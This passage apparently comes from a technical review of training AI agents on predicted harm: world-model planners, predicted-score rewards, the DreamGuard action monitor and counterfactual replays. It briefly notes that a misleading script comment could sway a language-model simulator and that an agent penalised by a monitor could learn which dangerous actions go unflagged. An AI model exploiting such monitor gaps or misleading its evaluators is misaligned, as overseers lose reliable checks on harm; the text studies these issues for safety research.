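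Oracle hindsight would have exposed the cheaper dishwasher. It was possible because the experiment had a complete table of products and their features. The 2025 paper's first version describes the system as giving the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome", while the later version describes a world model simulating the outcome. In either case, working out the outcome requires little more than looking up whether a product has a feature. No such table exists for the consequences of running a script on a company's servers. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query to a simulator may not capture long chains of cause and effect, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation.

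A trainer could use recorded accidents to find harms that a simulator misses. Replaying the circumstances of a known data loss in the simulator, for example, should produce a data loss at least some of the time. This test is useful for familiar harms, but it can't show whether the simulator misses harms that have never happened or that nobody recorded.

Keeping the simulator independent is also harder when the AI system takes actions itself. In the shop, the simulator needs to know only which product the customer bought, so a trainer can leave out everything the chatbot said. But an agent may act by running a migration script it wrote, and a simulator can't predict the script's effects without reading it. If the simulator is a language model, a comment in the script that describes a dangerous command as safe might influence the prediction. Running the script on a copy of the database avoids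 this, because comments don't change what the script does. A trainer could also remove the comments before the simulator reads the script, but misleading file and variable names would remain.

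## Collision avoidance with predicted risk in the planner's cost

A robot crossing a room full of obstacles can use a simulator directly, without an evaluator. It predicts where each of several routes leads and takes the one with the lowest cost. If the cost includes predicted harm, the robot weighs each route's risk before any collision can happen. A trainer could use the same calculation to produce an ex ante reward.

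### From predicted consequences to expected harm

The simulator can be a learned world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version that predicts the next state, the reward and a safety cost from a state and an action. A planner can query the model before each action, or a trainer can train a policy on the futures it predicts. A policy trained this way may keep the world model's errors even though it no longer uses the model.

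To compute expected harm, the planner first proposes a set of plans. The world model predicts many possible futures for each plan, since chance may affect what happens. The planner assigns each future a severity, which is zero if no harm occurs, and takes the average:

expected harm of a plan = total severity across its predicted futures ÷ number of futures

It then adds the result to the cost of the task itself:

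cost of a plan = task cost + λ × expected harm

The weight λ determines how much task performance the planner will give up to avoid one unit of harm. In the migration example, skipping the backup has an expected harm of 2 and making one adds 0.2 to the task cost, so the planner makes a backup when λ is above 0.1.

### Four world models and one planner

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested penalties of this kind on a simulated robot. Wang used them to guide a planner, not to train a policy. This is a single-author workshop paper from July 2026.

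The robot has to reach a goal in an arena 10 metres square, with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. It senses distances in 32 directions, up to 5 metres away, but can't directly observe how the obstacles are moving. A collision ends the episode. At each step, the planner samples 50 sequences of ten actions, and the world model predicts where each sequence would take the robot. The planner carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest cost and then plans again. The cost is the remaining distance to the goal, plus a small penalty for effort, plus λ times a risk penalty.

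Wang first compared four world models, all trained on the same 200 episodes and used with the same planner, and measured each model's collision rate over 200 test episodes.

| World model | Prediction error after ten steps | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model with a compressed internal state | 0.720 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three physics-based models | 0.898 | 38% |
| Single physics-based model with a learned correction | 1.176 | 18% |
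| Fully learned model | 1.470 | 14% |

Better prediction didn't reliably mean fewer collisions. The ensemble had the second-lowest prediction error and by far the most collisions. When Wang trained the fully learned model on 400 episodes instead of 25, its prediction error fell by 70%, but its collision rate only fell from 16% to 14%. According to Wang, the obstacles' hidden motion distorts the predictions for all candidate sequences in much the same way, which leaves their ranking intact.

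Wang concluded that the three single models planned equally well because their average rewards were equivalent within a margin of 1.0. That margin is wide for safety. Reaching the goal adds 5 to the reward and a collision subtracts 5, so a model could replace successes with collisions in about 10% of episodes and still fall within the margin.

### How each penalty changed the collision rate

Wang then kept the world model and planner fixed and compared four risk penalties:

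- **Model uncertainty** measures how much predictions of the next state disagree, either between the members of an ensemble or between repeated predictions with random parts of one network switched off.
- **The collision predictor** is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether a collision followed. The penalty adds up its predicted probabilities along the planned route.
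- **Time to collision** is the predicted number of steps before the robot comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, with a larger penalty for an earlier approach.
- **Distance to obstacles** penalizes a route according to the closest it is predicted to come to any obstacle.

Each condition used the same 200 episodes, with the same starting positions, goals and obstacles.

| Penalty | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
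|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to obstacles | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The evidence that penalizing uncertainty doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it makes things worse. Wang gives no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 17. Wang did test the difference between 34% and the collision predictor's 14% and found it highly significant.

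The starting rate of 26% is also a weak baseline. With λ at 0, the planner's cost has no term for obstacles, so it doesn't penalize collisions. Wang doesn't say which world model this comparison used, and 26% matches none of the four collision rates in the earlier comparison.

The collision predictor comes closest to measuring expected harm. When the probabilities are small, their sum is roughly the chance of a collision somewhere along the route. The planner gives every collision the same weight, λ, in place of a measure of severity. Assuming it measures distance in metres, a planner with λ = 5 penalizes a certain collision as much as finishing 5 metres farther from the goal, and a 1% risk as much as finishing 5 centimetres farther away.

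This also means the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable, because a weight of 5 on a probability isn't equivalent to a weight of 5 on a distance. A heavier weight might have brought the collision predictor's collision rate below 14%, but it might also have stopped the robot from reaching its goal, which Wang warns excessive penalties can do. The comparison gives only collision rates, so it doesn't show how much progress the robot gave up for safety.

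The distance penalty had an advantage because the simulator defines a collision as coming too close to an obstacle. For most harms, a predictor trained on past outcomes is more realistic, since no sensor measures how close a script is to destroying a database, for example. Wang considers the penalty based on such a predictor the most transferable of the three that succeeded.

### Why uncertainty about the next state isn't risk

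A world model can predict with certainty that an action will cause harm. If three copies of a model all predict that a command will delete the database, their disagreement is zero. The same copies might disagree widely about whether a harmless backup will take one minute or five. A penalty on disagreement would then steer the agent away from the backup and towards the deletion.

Disagreement can also be zero when the outcome depends on chance. If all three copies predict a 2% chance of losing the data if the backup is skipped, they agree completely, but the expected harm is still 2.

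Something similar happened in the arena. Once the robot had detected an obstacle, the model could predict its surroundings fairly well, and much of the remaining uncertainty lay in open areas where the model had little data. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, with 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang argues that the penalty pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps, where its position was easier to predict and collisions were more likely.

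Uncertainty is still useful for showing where the world model's predictions are less trustworthy. Many planners therefore penalize it to stay close to situations the model has seen. Wang expects such penalties to work better when the system can observe everything relevant and small changes in action have small effects.

It would make more sense to measure how uncertain the model is about the harm itself. Suppose three predictors put the risk of data loss during a migration at 1%, 2% and 12%. Expected harm is calculated from their average, 5%, while their disagreement is a reason to investigate further or add a safety margin. Disagreement about how long the migration will take would not change the expected harm or justify the extra caution.

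Wang proposes testing any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. One measure is the chance that a random state leading to a collision gets a higher risk value than a random safe one. On this measure, model uncertainty scored 0.60, below Wang's suggested minimum of 0.65, while the collision predictor scored 0.97 and distance to obstacles scored 1.00. Wang recommends the same check for language models, whose uncertainty about the next word, like the robot's uncertainty about its position, does not measure harm. The paper includes no language-model experiment. The check requires recorded harms, so it is hardest to carry out when harm is rare.

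### Why searching finds underestimated risks

Even an unbiased risk estimate becomes misleading when a planner uses it to choose among many plans. Suppose 50 plans each carry a true risk of 5%, and the planner estimates each risk with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the planner picks the lowest. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard errors below the truth:

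5% − 2.25 × 2% = 0.5%

The plan that looks safest therefore has an estimated risk of about 0.5%, a tenth of its true risk. The underestimate grows as the planner compares more plans. The lowest estimate would be about 1.9% with 10 plans and usually zero with 200.

This is harmless if the planner has to take one of the 50 plans, since all are equally risky. But suppose there is also a slower plan with a known risk of 1%. A planner that minimizes estimated risk would reject the slower plan about 68% of the time, because at least one of the 50 would appear safer.

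Estimating the chosen plan's risk again with fresh predictions corrects the problem if the original errors came from chance, for example because the first estimate used few predicted futures. In that case, the new estimate will average 5%. Re-estimating won't help if the world model has overlooked something specific to that plan, because the second estimate will repeat the mistake.

An error shared by all 50 plans cancels out when the planner compares them with one another, but not when it compares them with the slower plan, whose risk is known from another source. If the world model understates the risk of each of the 50 plans by 4.5 points, they all appear safer than the slower plan.

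A planner runs a new search at every step, and its errors may differ between searches, whereas a policy trained on a fixed estimator drifts towards the same underestimated risks throughout training.

### Predicted results as a training reward

Two projects from 2026 trained language-model agents using a language model's predictions as the reward. The model predicted how well machine-learning research would turn out, not whether an action would cause harm. The aim was to save money, because running a real experiment takes far more computing time than predicting its result.

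In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to enter data-science competitions. An agent writes a program that builds a predictive model, and the program's score is its percentile on the competition's leaderboard. In their method, World Model RL (WMRL), a frozen copy of the agent's original language model reads the task and the program and predicts the score. This prediction is the agent's reward during training.

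The predictions are biased and noisy, so the researchers also ran the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts to get real scores. They fitted a curve from predicted scores to real ones and used it to correct all the predictions. They also gave groups with real scores more weight in training when the corrected predictions were less accurate.

The table shows average percentiles on competitions that the agents hadn't trained on, along with the total computing time for training.

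| Reward in training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Real scores only | 15.2 (883 GPU-hours) | 18.8 (1,174 GPU-hours) |
| Predicted scores only | 12.9 (269 GPU-hours) | 16.1 (330 GPU-hours) |
| Predicted scores, corrected | 16.4 (286 GPU-hours) | 21.6 (349 GPU-hours) |

Predictions alone produced most of the improvement. Adding real scores for a tenth of the groups produced the rest, but this depended on the method's two corrections. When Yang and colleagues mixed real and predicted scores without either correction, the agents reached only 13.5 and 16.8.

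They also proved a limit on how much uncorrected predictions can worsen the result of training. Under assumptions that rule out getting stuck at a poor solution, the final average score falls short of the best possible one by at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second depends on the noise, and smaller updates can reduce it. The third grows with the square of the largest bias, and neither more training nor smaller updates will reduce it. This is an upper limit, so a biased predictor may do less damage in practice, but in the migration example a steady underestimate permanently reverses the choice.

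WMRL would cause difficulties if a trainer applied it to harm estimates, because its fitted curve never decreases and so can't reverse a ranking. If the predictor gives the reckless migration a lower risk than the careful one, the correction can at best make the two estimates equal.

A more basic problem is that the weighting would put luck back into the reward if it were applied to harm. Yang and colleagues consider a task where chance decides the result, so nobody could predict it by reading the program. The predictions then look inaccurate and the method relies more on real scores, which Yang and colleagues present as a safeguard. But even a correct 2% forecast of harm never matches the actual outcome, which is either a loss or no loss, and the method would treat this gap as a fault in the forecast.

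### Testing the options that look best

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. Their method, LM2LM, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to predict how much each proposal would improve a model. The predictor relies on real experimental results that the researchers include in its prompt, and isn't trained for the task.

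They began with 100 results. At three points during training, they took the agent's current proposals, ran those with the highest predicted gains, and added the outcomes to the predictor's prompt, for a total of 200 real experiments. This tests the proposals that training is about to reinforce, where an overestimate would do the most damage.

In a comparison run without these tests, the predictor kept the same 100 results throughout. The researchers measured how often it picked the better of two proposals, where guessing would give 0.5. Its accuracy fell from 0.72 early in training to 0.37 by step 128, so it was wrong more often than right about the proposals the agent had learned to make. With updated results, its accuracy at step 128 was 0.61.

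One proposed change to the training algorithm of a model called NanoChat accounts for part of the decline. The predictor predicted that the change would help, with a score between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real score was −1.46. In the run without updates, the share of the agent's NanoChat proposals that used this change rose from 30% at first to 79% by step 64. In the other run, the first round of testing revealed the mistake, and the share fell to 8%.

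The choice of tests mattered as much as their number. The main measure was the average reduction in *bits per byte*, the amount of information a model needs to encode each byte of text. All three of these versions used 200 real experiments:

| Source of the second 100 results | Average improvement (thousandths of a bit per byte) |
|---|---|
| Current proposals with the highest predictions | 17.06 |
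| Random additions to the initial results | 14.76 |
| Random current proposals | 10.84 |

For harm, the equivalent would be to test the actions that the estimator rates as safe and that the agent increasingly prefers. A trainer could do this in a sandbox with copies of the data, but it would take many more tests than evaluating research proposals, where a single experiment is informative. When Lin and colleagues repeated an unchanged training recipe, the results had a standard deviation of at most 5.6 on the table's scale, well below the average improvement of 17. If each migration has a 2% risk of loss, a trainer would need 35 test migrations for an even chance of seeing at least one loss, and far more to measure the risk.

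LM2LM also caps extreme predictions so that a few of them can't dominate training. That is sensible for predicted research gains, but capping predicted harm could make losing a whole database count no more than losing a few files.

### How far the predictions can be trusted

LM2LM builds on an earlier test of the same kind of predictor. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 real experiments from nine research settings and had a language model predict the results of experiments it hadn't seen. They compared its ranking of the experiments with the true ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. In five settings, the average correlation was 0.51 when the model relied on general knowledge and 0.77 when its prompt included past results from the same setting.

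Records of past results helped more than a better model or more reasoning. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. The weakest of 13 language models outperformed the strongest when only the weakest had records. If harm prediction works the same way, a log of past accidents would help more than a better estimator.

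Records from other settings are less dependable. They raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, but caused large errors in a simpler method that averages the most similar past experiments. In one case, this method predicted that a change to the training algorithm would help, because similar changes had usually helped elsewhere. The change did harm in the new setting, which already used that kind of algorithm. The language model had predicted the harm almost exactly without any records. A similar mistake could happen with migrations, because a script that ran safely on one company's servers may be dangerous on another's.

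This predictor is also hard to use for rare harms because the researchers asked it for the median result. The median result of skipping the backup is a successful migration, whether the risk of a loss is 2% or 40%. An estimator of expected harm has to predict the average, or give a probability for each kind of loss.

A reliable world model may still be of little use to an agent that has to decide when to consult it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave agents an exact copy of their environment in which to try out actions first. The tasks included pushing boxes to target squares and controlling a robot arm. Most of the models they tested did worse on average with the copy than without it. Some hardly ever used it, and others misread the results or failed to act on them. A trainer who computes expected harm outside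 the agent avoids this problem, because the agent doesn't have to run or interpret the simulation.

### Checking actions in deployment

A world model can also prevent harm without changing the agent's policy. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check each action of a language-model agent just before it takes effect. It then allows the action, holds it as a precaution or blocks it, and these decisions are not used to train the agent.

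DreamGuard keeps a compressed summary of what the agent has done, predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, and produces two scores. The first estimates whether the action would be immediately hazardous. The second estimates whether the agent is moving towards a hazard over several steps, for example by copying a confidential file into a shared folder before creating a public link to it. In training, the target for the second score is highest at the hazardous action and lower for earlier steps.

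DreamGuard's training labels mark actions that would cause a hazardous outcome if the agent carried them out. A language model proposed the labels and two people reviewed them, so no real harm had to occur first. DreamGuard is the only system in this group that tests hazard prediction for language-model agents. Its scores measure how likely an action is to be hazardous, but not how severe the harm would be.

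The researchers trained DreamGuard on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, and set its alarm thresholds there. They then applied the same thresholds to three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift result is impressive but is probably based on few cases. All the detection and false-alarm rates reported for it are multiples of 1/27, which suggests 27 unsafe runs and 27 safe ones. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, DreamGuard missed about a quarter of the unsafe runs, and its false-alarm rate was three to eight times as high as on SafetyDrift.

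False alarms matter more when hazards are rare. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, only about one alarm in 380 would be genuine at the AgentDojo rates. In deployment, the other alarms would interrupt harmless work. If a trainer turned them into penalties, the agent would learn to avoid harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones. It would also learn which dangerous actions go unflagged. These tests didn't cover that effect because no agent was training against DreamGuard.

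## Replaying a decision to separate its risk from its luck

A trainer who can restore the situation an agent faced can run the decision again, either with new luck or with the same luck and a different action. The trainer then doesn't have to judge the agent by a single outcome.

Suppose a driver runs a red light at a crossing where this causes a collision 1% of the time, and no car comes. *Fresh rollouts* start again from the moment before the crossing and draw new traffic each time. The share that end in a collision estimates the risk, whatever happened to the real driver. A *shared-randomness replay* keeps the original traffic and changes only the act, from running the light to stopping. Since no car came, neither version ends in a collision, and the replay shows no difference in harm.

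An ex ante reward can therefore come from fresh rollouts but not from a single replay with shared randomness. If the reward also counts travel time, running the red light even scores higher in that replay than stopping.

Estimating a small risk takes many fresh rollouts. If the risk of a collision is 1%, a batch of 100 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰), which makes the estimated risk zero. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collision takes about 300 rollouts, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the risk takes about 9,900. If the simulator is accurate, the estimates are still right on average, because the batches with collisions make up for those without.

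Replaying both acts with the same random events helps when chance affects both. Suppose traffic makes the length of the journey vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and running the light saves one minute. Measuring that saving with a standard error of half a minute takes about 800 pairs of journeys if each journey has separate traffic, but only one pair if both journeys have the same traffic. A shared-randomness replay therefore measures the benefit of running the light almost perfectly, but shows the harm only in the 1% of cases where a car came.

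A trainer can also combine the two methods by drawing new traffic many times and trying both acts under each draw. This cancels the delays and measures the risk, but 100 draws still produce no collision 37% of the time.

### Measuring what one firefighter prevented

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested how much shared luck matters. In its simulator, FLARE, eight agents play hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. They wet or clear cells of a 64 × 64 grid while a fire spreads partly at random. FLARE can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator.

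To calculate an agent's credit for one step, FLARE runs the step with and without that agent's treatment, using the same random draws for the spread of the fire. The credit is the amount of burning that the treatment prevented.

Moghaddasi compared shared draws with independent draws for the two runs on 32 saved moments, under an earlier version of the rules. The credit was never negative with shared draws, but it was negative in 46.9% of samples with independent draws. A negative credit would mean the agent had made the fire worse, which FLARE's rules make impossible. Both methods have the same expected value, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages whether or not the draws are linked. But independent draws made the variance 934 times as large, so matching the precision of shared draws would take 934 times as many samples.

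Moghaddasi then trained agents with three rewards and compared their burn scores. The burn score is the average burning time of every cell on the map, with each cell's time capped.

| Reward in training | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The team's result, shared by all eight agents | 26.6% |
| Number of cells the agent treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Burning prevented, measured by replay | 20.9% |

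The replay reward performed best in all eight sets of matched runs. Counting treated cells, without any replay, produced about a third of the improvement over the shared reward.

Simulated fire damage is closer to harm than most outcomes in this field. Still, the replay reward is not ex ante, because treating a cell earns no reward if the fire would have missed that cell anyway in that draw. The reward also covers only one step, so a cleared strip gets no credit for fire it stops later.

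Moghaddasi also tried estimating each agent's credit with a neural network instead of replaying decisions. The network predicted the team's result for each of an agent's 20 possible actions, and the agent's credit was the prediction for its chosen action minus the average prediction under its policy. Agents trained this way had a burn score of 27.0%, no better than agents trained with the shared reward. Four of these networks explained more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large.

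A network can evidently be bad at predicting how much one act changes the outcome of a situation even if it predicts the outcome itself well. Similarly, a harm estimator could learn which databases are fragile without learning what difference a backup makes. Testing its forecasts against outcomes might not reveal this flaw.

Replays over longer periods are much noisier, even with shared draws. Moghaddasi replayed each action to the end of the fire. Sixteen replays per action were enough to show that the networks' credit was far too large, but 256, tried for one network, were too few to rank an agent's actions reliably.

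### Editing a recorded episode

FLARE is a simulator, so it can replay a fire exactly. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to predict the replay. Their *counterfactual world model* takes a recorded step and a different action, and predicts what would have happened with the same luck. An ordinary world model would have to generate the traffic at the driver's crossing, while a counterfactual one can take it from the recording. Kim and colleagues compare this to editing something that exists rather than generating something new.

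They build these models in two ways. If a simulator is available, they run it twice with the same random events but different actions, and train the model to predict one result from the other. If they have only ordinary recordings, they train a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image in a series of steps. They run those steps backwards from a recorded frame to recover the noise that would have produced it, then forwards with a different action to get the counterfactual frame.

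The training method REINFORCE Look Back (RLB) starts with one real episode. From a state in that episode, it generates several alternative versions in which the policy chooses its actions again but the luck stays as recorded. Like Dr. GRPO, it compares each version's total reward with the average of the others, but in RLB every version in the group has the same luck.

RLB is unbiased if the counterfactuals are exact. On its own, each alternative version is an ordinary sample of the policy's actions and their outcomes, because the recorded luck came from the usual distribution and didn't depend on the action. Sharing the luck affects only the correlation between versions. Each version draws its actions separately, so the average of the others carries no information about the action it is compared with.

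### When sharing luck adds noise

Unbiasedness doesn't guarantee that RLB has less noise. Kim and colleagues divide the effect of luck into two parts. The first is how much luck changes the policy's average reward, with standard deviation *s*. The second is how much luck changes the advantage or disadvantage of particular actions relative to that average, and *d* is the largest standard deviation of this part for any course of action. With *m* versions in a group, they prove that RLB has no more variance than the same method with independent luck whenever

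*s* ≥ (1 + √(*m* + 4)) × *d*

For groups of four, *s* has to be at least 3.8 times *d*. Traffic delays easily meet this condition because they affect both choices equally, but collision risk does not meet it. If the policy runs the light half the time, only collisions count, and the recording always shows whether a car came, then *s* and *d* are equal. In that case, the exact formula for groups of four gives a variance about 75% higher when the luck is shared, because four drivers who meet the same traffic test the crossing only once, instead of the four times they would with different traffic.

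In this example, sharing luck reduces the variance only if delays and other common luck have a standard deviation above about 6% of the loss from a collision. The method therefore removes luck unrelated to the risky act, which can be most of the noise, but it doesn't make a rare harm easier to find.

The first experiment in *Look Back* involves a lot of common luck. An agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and should choose the same number. Random noise shifts its choice before scoring, and the score falls with the square of the error, so a poor choice can score well by chance. The best policy scores 0 on average, and choosing at random scores about −73. The table shows the results after 10 million attempts in groups of four, for two levels of noise.

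| Standard deviation of the noise | Independent luck | Shared luck |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −38.9 | −15.0 |
| 60 | −56.9 | −25.5 |

For a policy that chose at random, sharing luck within each group of attempts cut the variance of the update by a factor of 12 at the lower noise level and 45 at the higher one. With almost no noise, it made no difference. Groups of four or eight attempts worked best. With the total number of attempts fixed, larger groups meant fewer separate draws of luck, so the variance rose again.

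### Fewer collisions in the dinosaur game

Another experiment used a version of Chrome Dino, a browser game in which a running dinosaur must jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles that appear at random. Passing an obstacle earns 1 point and hitting one loses 1. Kim and colleagues trained 15 policies with each method and tested each policy on 100 games.

| Training method | Collisions per obstacle | Standard deviation between runs |
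|---|---|---|
| Independent luck, game simulator | 7.31% | 14.21 points |
| Shared luck, game simulator (RLB) | 3.29% | 0.36 points |
| Independent luck, ordinary world model | 7.89% | 14.10 points |
| Shared luck, counterfactual world model | 3.77% | 1.15 points |
| PPO, without replays | 3.27% | 0.86 points |

RLB's average collision rate was less than half that of independent rollouts, but the comparison is misleading because results varied so much between runs. The difference is 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.7. Independent rollouts had a standard deviation of 14 around an average of 7, which suggests that a few runs failed badly, since a collision rate can't be negative. One run at about 59% and 14 at about 3.6% would produce these figures. If so, a typical run with independent luck was almost as good as one with shared luck, and the main benefit of RLB was avoiding an occasional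 very bad run.

PPO did just as well on average without any replays, although its results varied more. The experiment supports using shared luck to make this kind of training more dependable, but it is much weaker evidence that the resulting policies are safer than those from a good standard method.

### Using an estimate as a baseline or a replacement

A trainer can subtract a risk estimate from the outcome reward as a baseline, or use the estimate to replace the outcome reward. Errors in the estimate matter much less when it is a baseline.

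Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, however inaccurate the baseline is, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. In any given situation, the parameter changes that would make each action more likely average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. Multiplying all these changes by the same baseline still gives an average of zero.

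In the migration example, an estimator that puts the risk of loss at 0.1% instead of 2% gives skipping the backup a value of 0.9 and making one a value of 0.8. Rewarding the policy with these estimates instead of real outcomes would therefore favour the reckless route. If the estimates are used as a baseline instead, and the policy chooses each route half the time, the baseline is their average, 0.85. Real outcomes average −1 without the backup and 0.8 with it. Subtracting the baseline leaves −1.85 and −0.05, so the careful route is still ahead by 1.8.

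The amount the trainer subtracts must not depend on the agent's action. If the trainer subtracted the true expected reward of the route the agent took, both routes would average zero and the agent would learn nothing about which to choose.

A counterfactual world model could break this condition if traces of the real action leaked into its predictions. Kim and colleagues checked for this in the dinosaur game. A classifier could identify the real action from the recovered noise 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But when given the counterfactual frame the model generated from that noise, the classifier did no better than when given only the preceding frame and the new action, so the traces in the noise apparently didn't reach the predictions.

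A baseline is safe, but it leaves the outcome, and therefore luck, in the reward. With a baseline of 0.85, a reckless migration still scores 0.15 when it ends well, which happens 98% of the time. The standard deviation from rare losses is still 14. Only replacing the outcome with an estimate can remove that luck, but the agent then learns the estimator's mistakes.

RLB with a learned model falls between the two. It also trains on the alternative versions, using rewards the model predicts, so only one version in a group of four has a real outcome. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is at most the model's average error in predicted reward times a constant that depends on the policy.

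If the model can't represent lost data, the expected loss of 2 counts at only a quarter of its weight in groups of four. Skipping the backup still appears worse by 2/4 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training favours the right choice. In groups of 20, skipping appears better by 0.2 − 2/20 = 0.1, so training favours the wrong choice. A cautious trainer could use the imagined versions only as a baseline and reinforce only what really happened, but training would then draw on fewer attempts.

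The quality of the model also depends on how much it has to predict. In the number-matching task with the most noise, an ordinary world model introduced a bias 1.79 times the size of the correct update, compared with 0.003 times for the counterfactual model. The counterfactual model could take the noise from the recording, whereas the ordinary model had to learn the noise distribution.

### Four futures from the same morning

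Replays can also train language-model agents. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built SMB Bench, a simulation in which a model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. A missed delivery can reduce a customer's orders for weeks.

Each training example began on a morning between days 60 and 85, restored from another model's recorded run. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, continued from that morning to the end of the quarter four times. Each continuation had the same history and later random events as the recorded run. It earned a reward of 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the recorded run, and 0 otherwise.

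In one group, two continuations beat the recorded profit by $907 and $748, and two fell short by $94 and $105. The one that fell $94 short had withdrawn its protection for customers' orders, and the one that fell $105 short had run out of cash. All four had the same luck, so the difference came from the model's decisions, although the reward didn't show which of the many decisions mattered.

Bansal and colleagues then tested the model on a business it hadn't seen in training, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after. Its average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495 a quarter, but the improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance. The trained model withdrew protection from customers once per quarter instead of 5.8 times, and it lost more than $10,000 in one quarter instead of three. This is modest evidence that training with just 64 continuations made the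 model more consistent. The evidence concerns profit and lost customers, not harm to anyone's safety.

The all-or-nothing reward would be a poor choice for rare harms because skipping the backup would win 98% of the time, however bad the other 2% were. Preferences between single simulated outcomes have the same problem. When both choices are replayed with the same luck, the difference in their value is right on average, but a count of wins ignores how large each difference is.

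Bansal and colleagues avoided dollar amounts for a practical reason. A continuation that crashed received a $65,000 penalty, which made every other continuation in its group look excellent, even those more than $3,000 below the recorded profit. With dollar rewards, the share of continuations that finished properly fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the all-or-nothing reward. A trainer who wants severe harms to count in full would have to solve the same problem, for example by comparing each continuation with the fixed recorded run instead of the other continuations.

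### What a replay requires

All these experiments depend on software that can restore or reconstruct a past situation. FLARE has to save each agent's position, water supply and timers as well as the state of the fire. A company could copy a database before a migration and run several versions of the migration script on the copies. But it can't return a customer to how they were before reading an email, or make other people's servers repeat what they did earlier.

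A learned model avoids some of this, but needs much more computation. In the dinosaur game, 100 training updates took 7 minutes with the simulator and 75 minutes with the counterfactual world model. At that rate, a full run of 2,000 updates takes about 25 hours instead of two and a half. The model also made mistakes that would matter for safety. With the number of diffusion steps used for training, about 10% of the frames in a test of longer predictions contained an invented obstacle or lacked a real one. Doubling the number of steps reduced this to 4% but nearly doubled the running time.

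Some recordings don't include the chance events that a replay needs. If the driver stops and looks away, the recording may not show whether a car crossed. Similarly, if an agent refuses to run a script, the recording may not show what the script would have done. A counterfactual model can then only sample from the possibilities, so for the risky act it is again estimating a probability.

Even complete data on how often each act causes harm can't determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose two migration scripts each lose the data 2% of the time, and a run of the first script loses it. Three explanations fit those rates, but they differ on what would have happened if the second script had run instead. If a failing disk causes both scripts' losses, the second script would have lost the data too. If the causes are unrelated, it would have had a 2% chance of losing the data.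 If the first script fails only under heavy load and the second only under light load, the second would not have lost the data.

In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate the full range of counterfactual probabilities that fit a given set of ordinary probabilities. In one small example, an outcome normally has a 40% chance under the alternative act. Once we observe what followed the original act, the outcome's counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. A widely used causal model gives 35%. Lally and colleagues narrow the range to exactly 40% by adding two assumptions. One is that an outcome that could have happened but didn't should not become more likely in the counterfactual. The assumptions are reasonable, but we can't confirm them from the failure rates.

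Kim and colleagues prove that, in training, the choice of causal model affects only RLB's variance. RLB remains unbiased under any model that gives the right probabilities for each act. With a shared cause, the difference between the two scripts is always zero. With unrelated causes, each script does worse than the other in about 2% of cases, and the average difference is still zero.

The choice does matter if the reward penalizes an act for harm that the alternative would have avoided but gives no credit for harm that the act prevented. Both scripts are equally risky either way, but the first would then never be penalized if their harms share a cause, and would be penalized in about 2% of runs if they don't.

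## Medical treatment choices and harm measured against the alternative

A reward that penalizes an act only for harm the alternative would have avoided needs a way to measure that harm. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes one and illustrates it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but some of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

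An ex ante reward based on the risk of death is the same for both treatments. If a death counts as a harm of 1, each treatment has an expected harm of 0.2, and even a perfect simulator would give that figure. Removing luck from the reward doesn't help, because the treatments differ in what would have happened to the same patients without them.

### Comparing each outcome with a default

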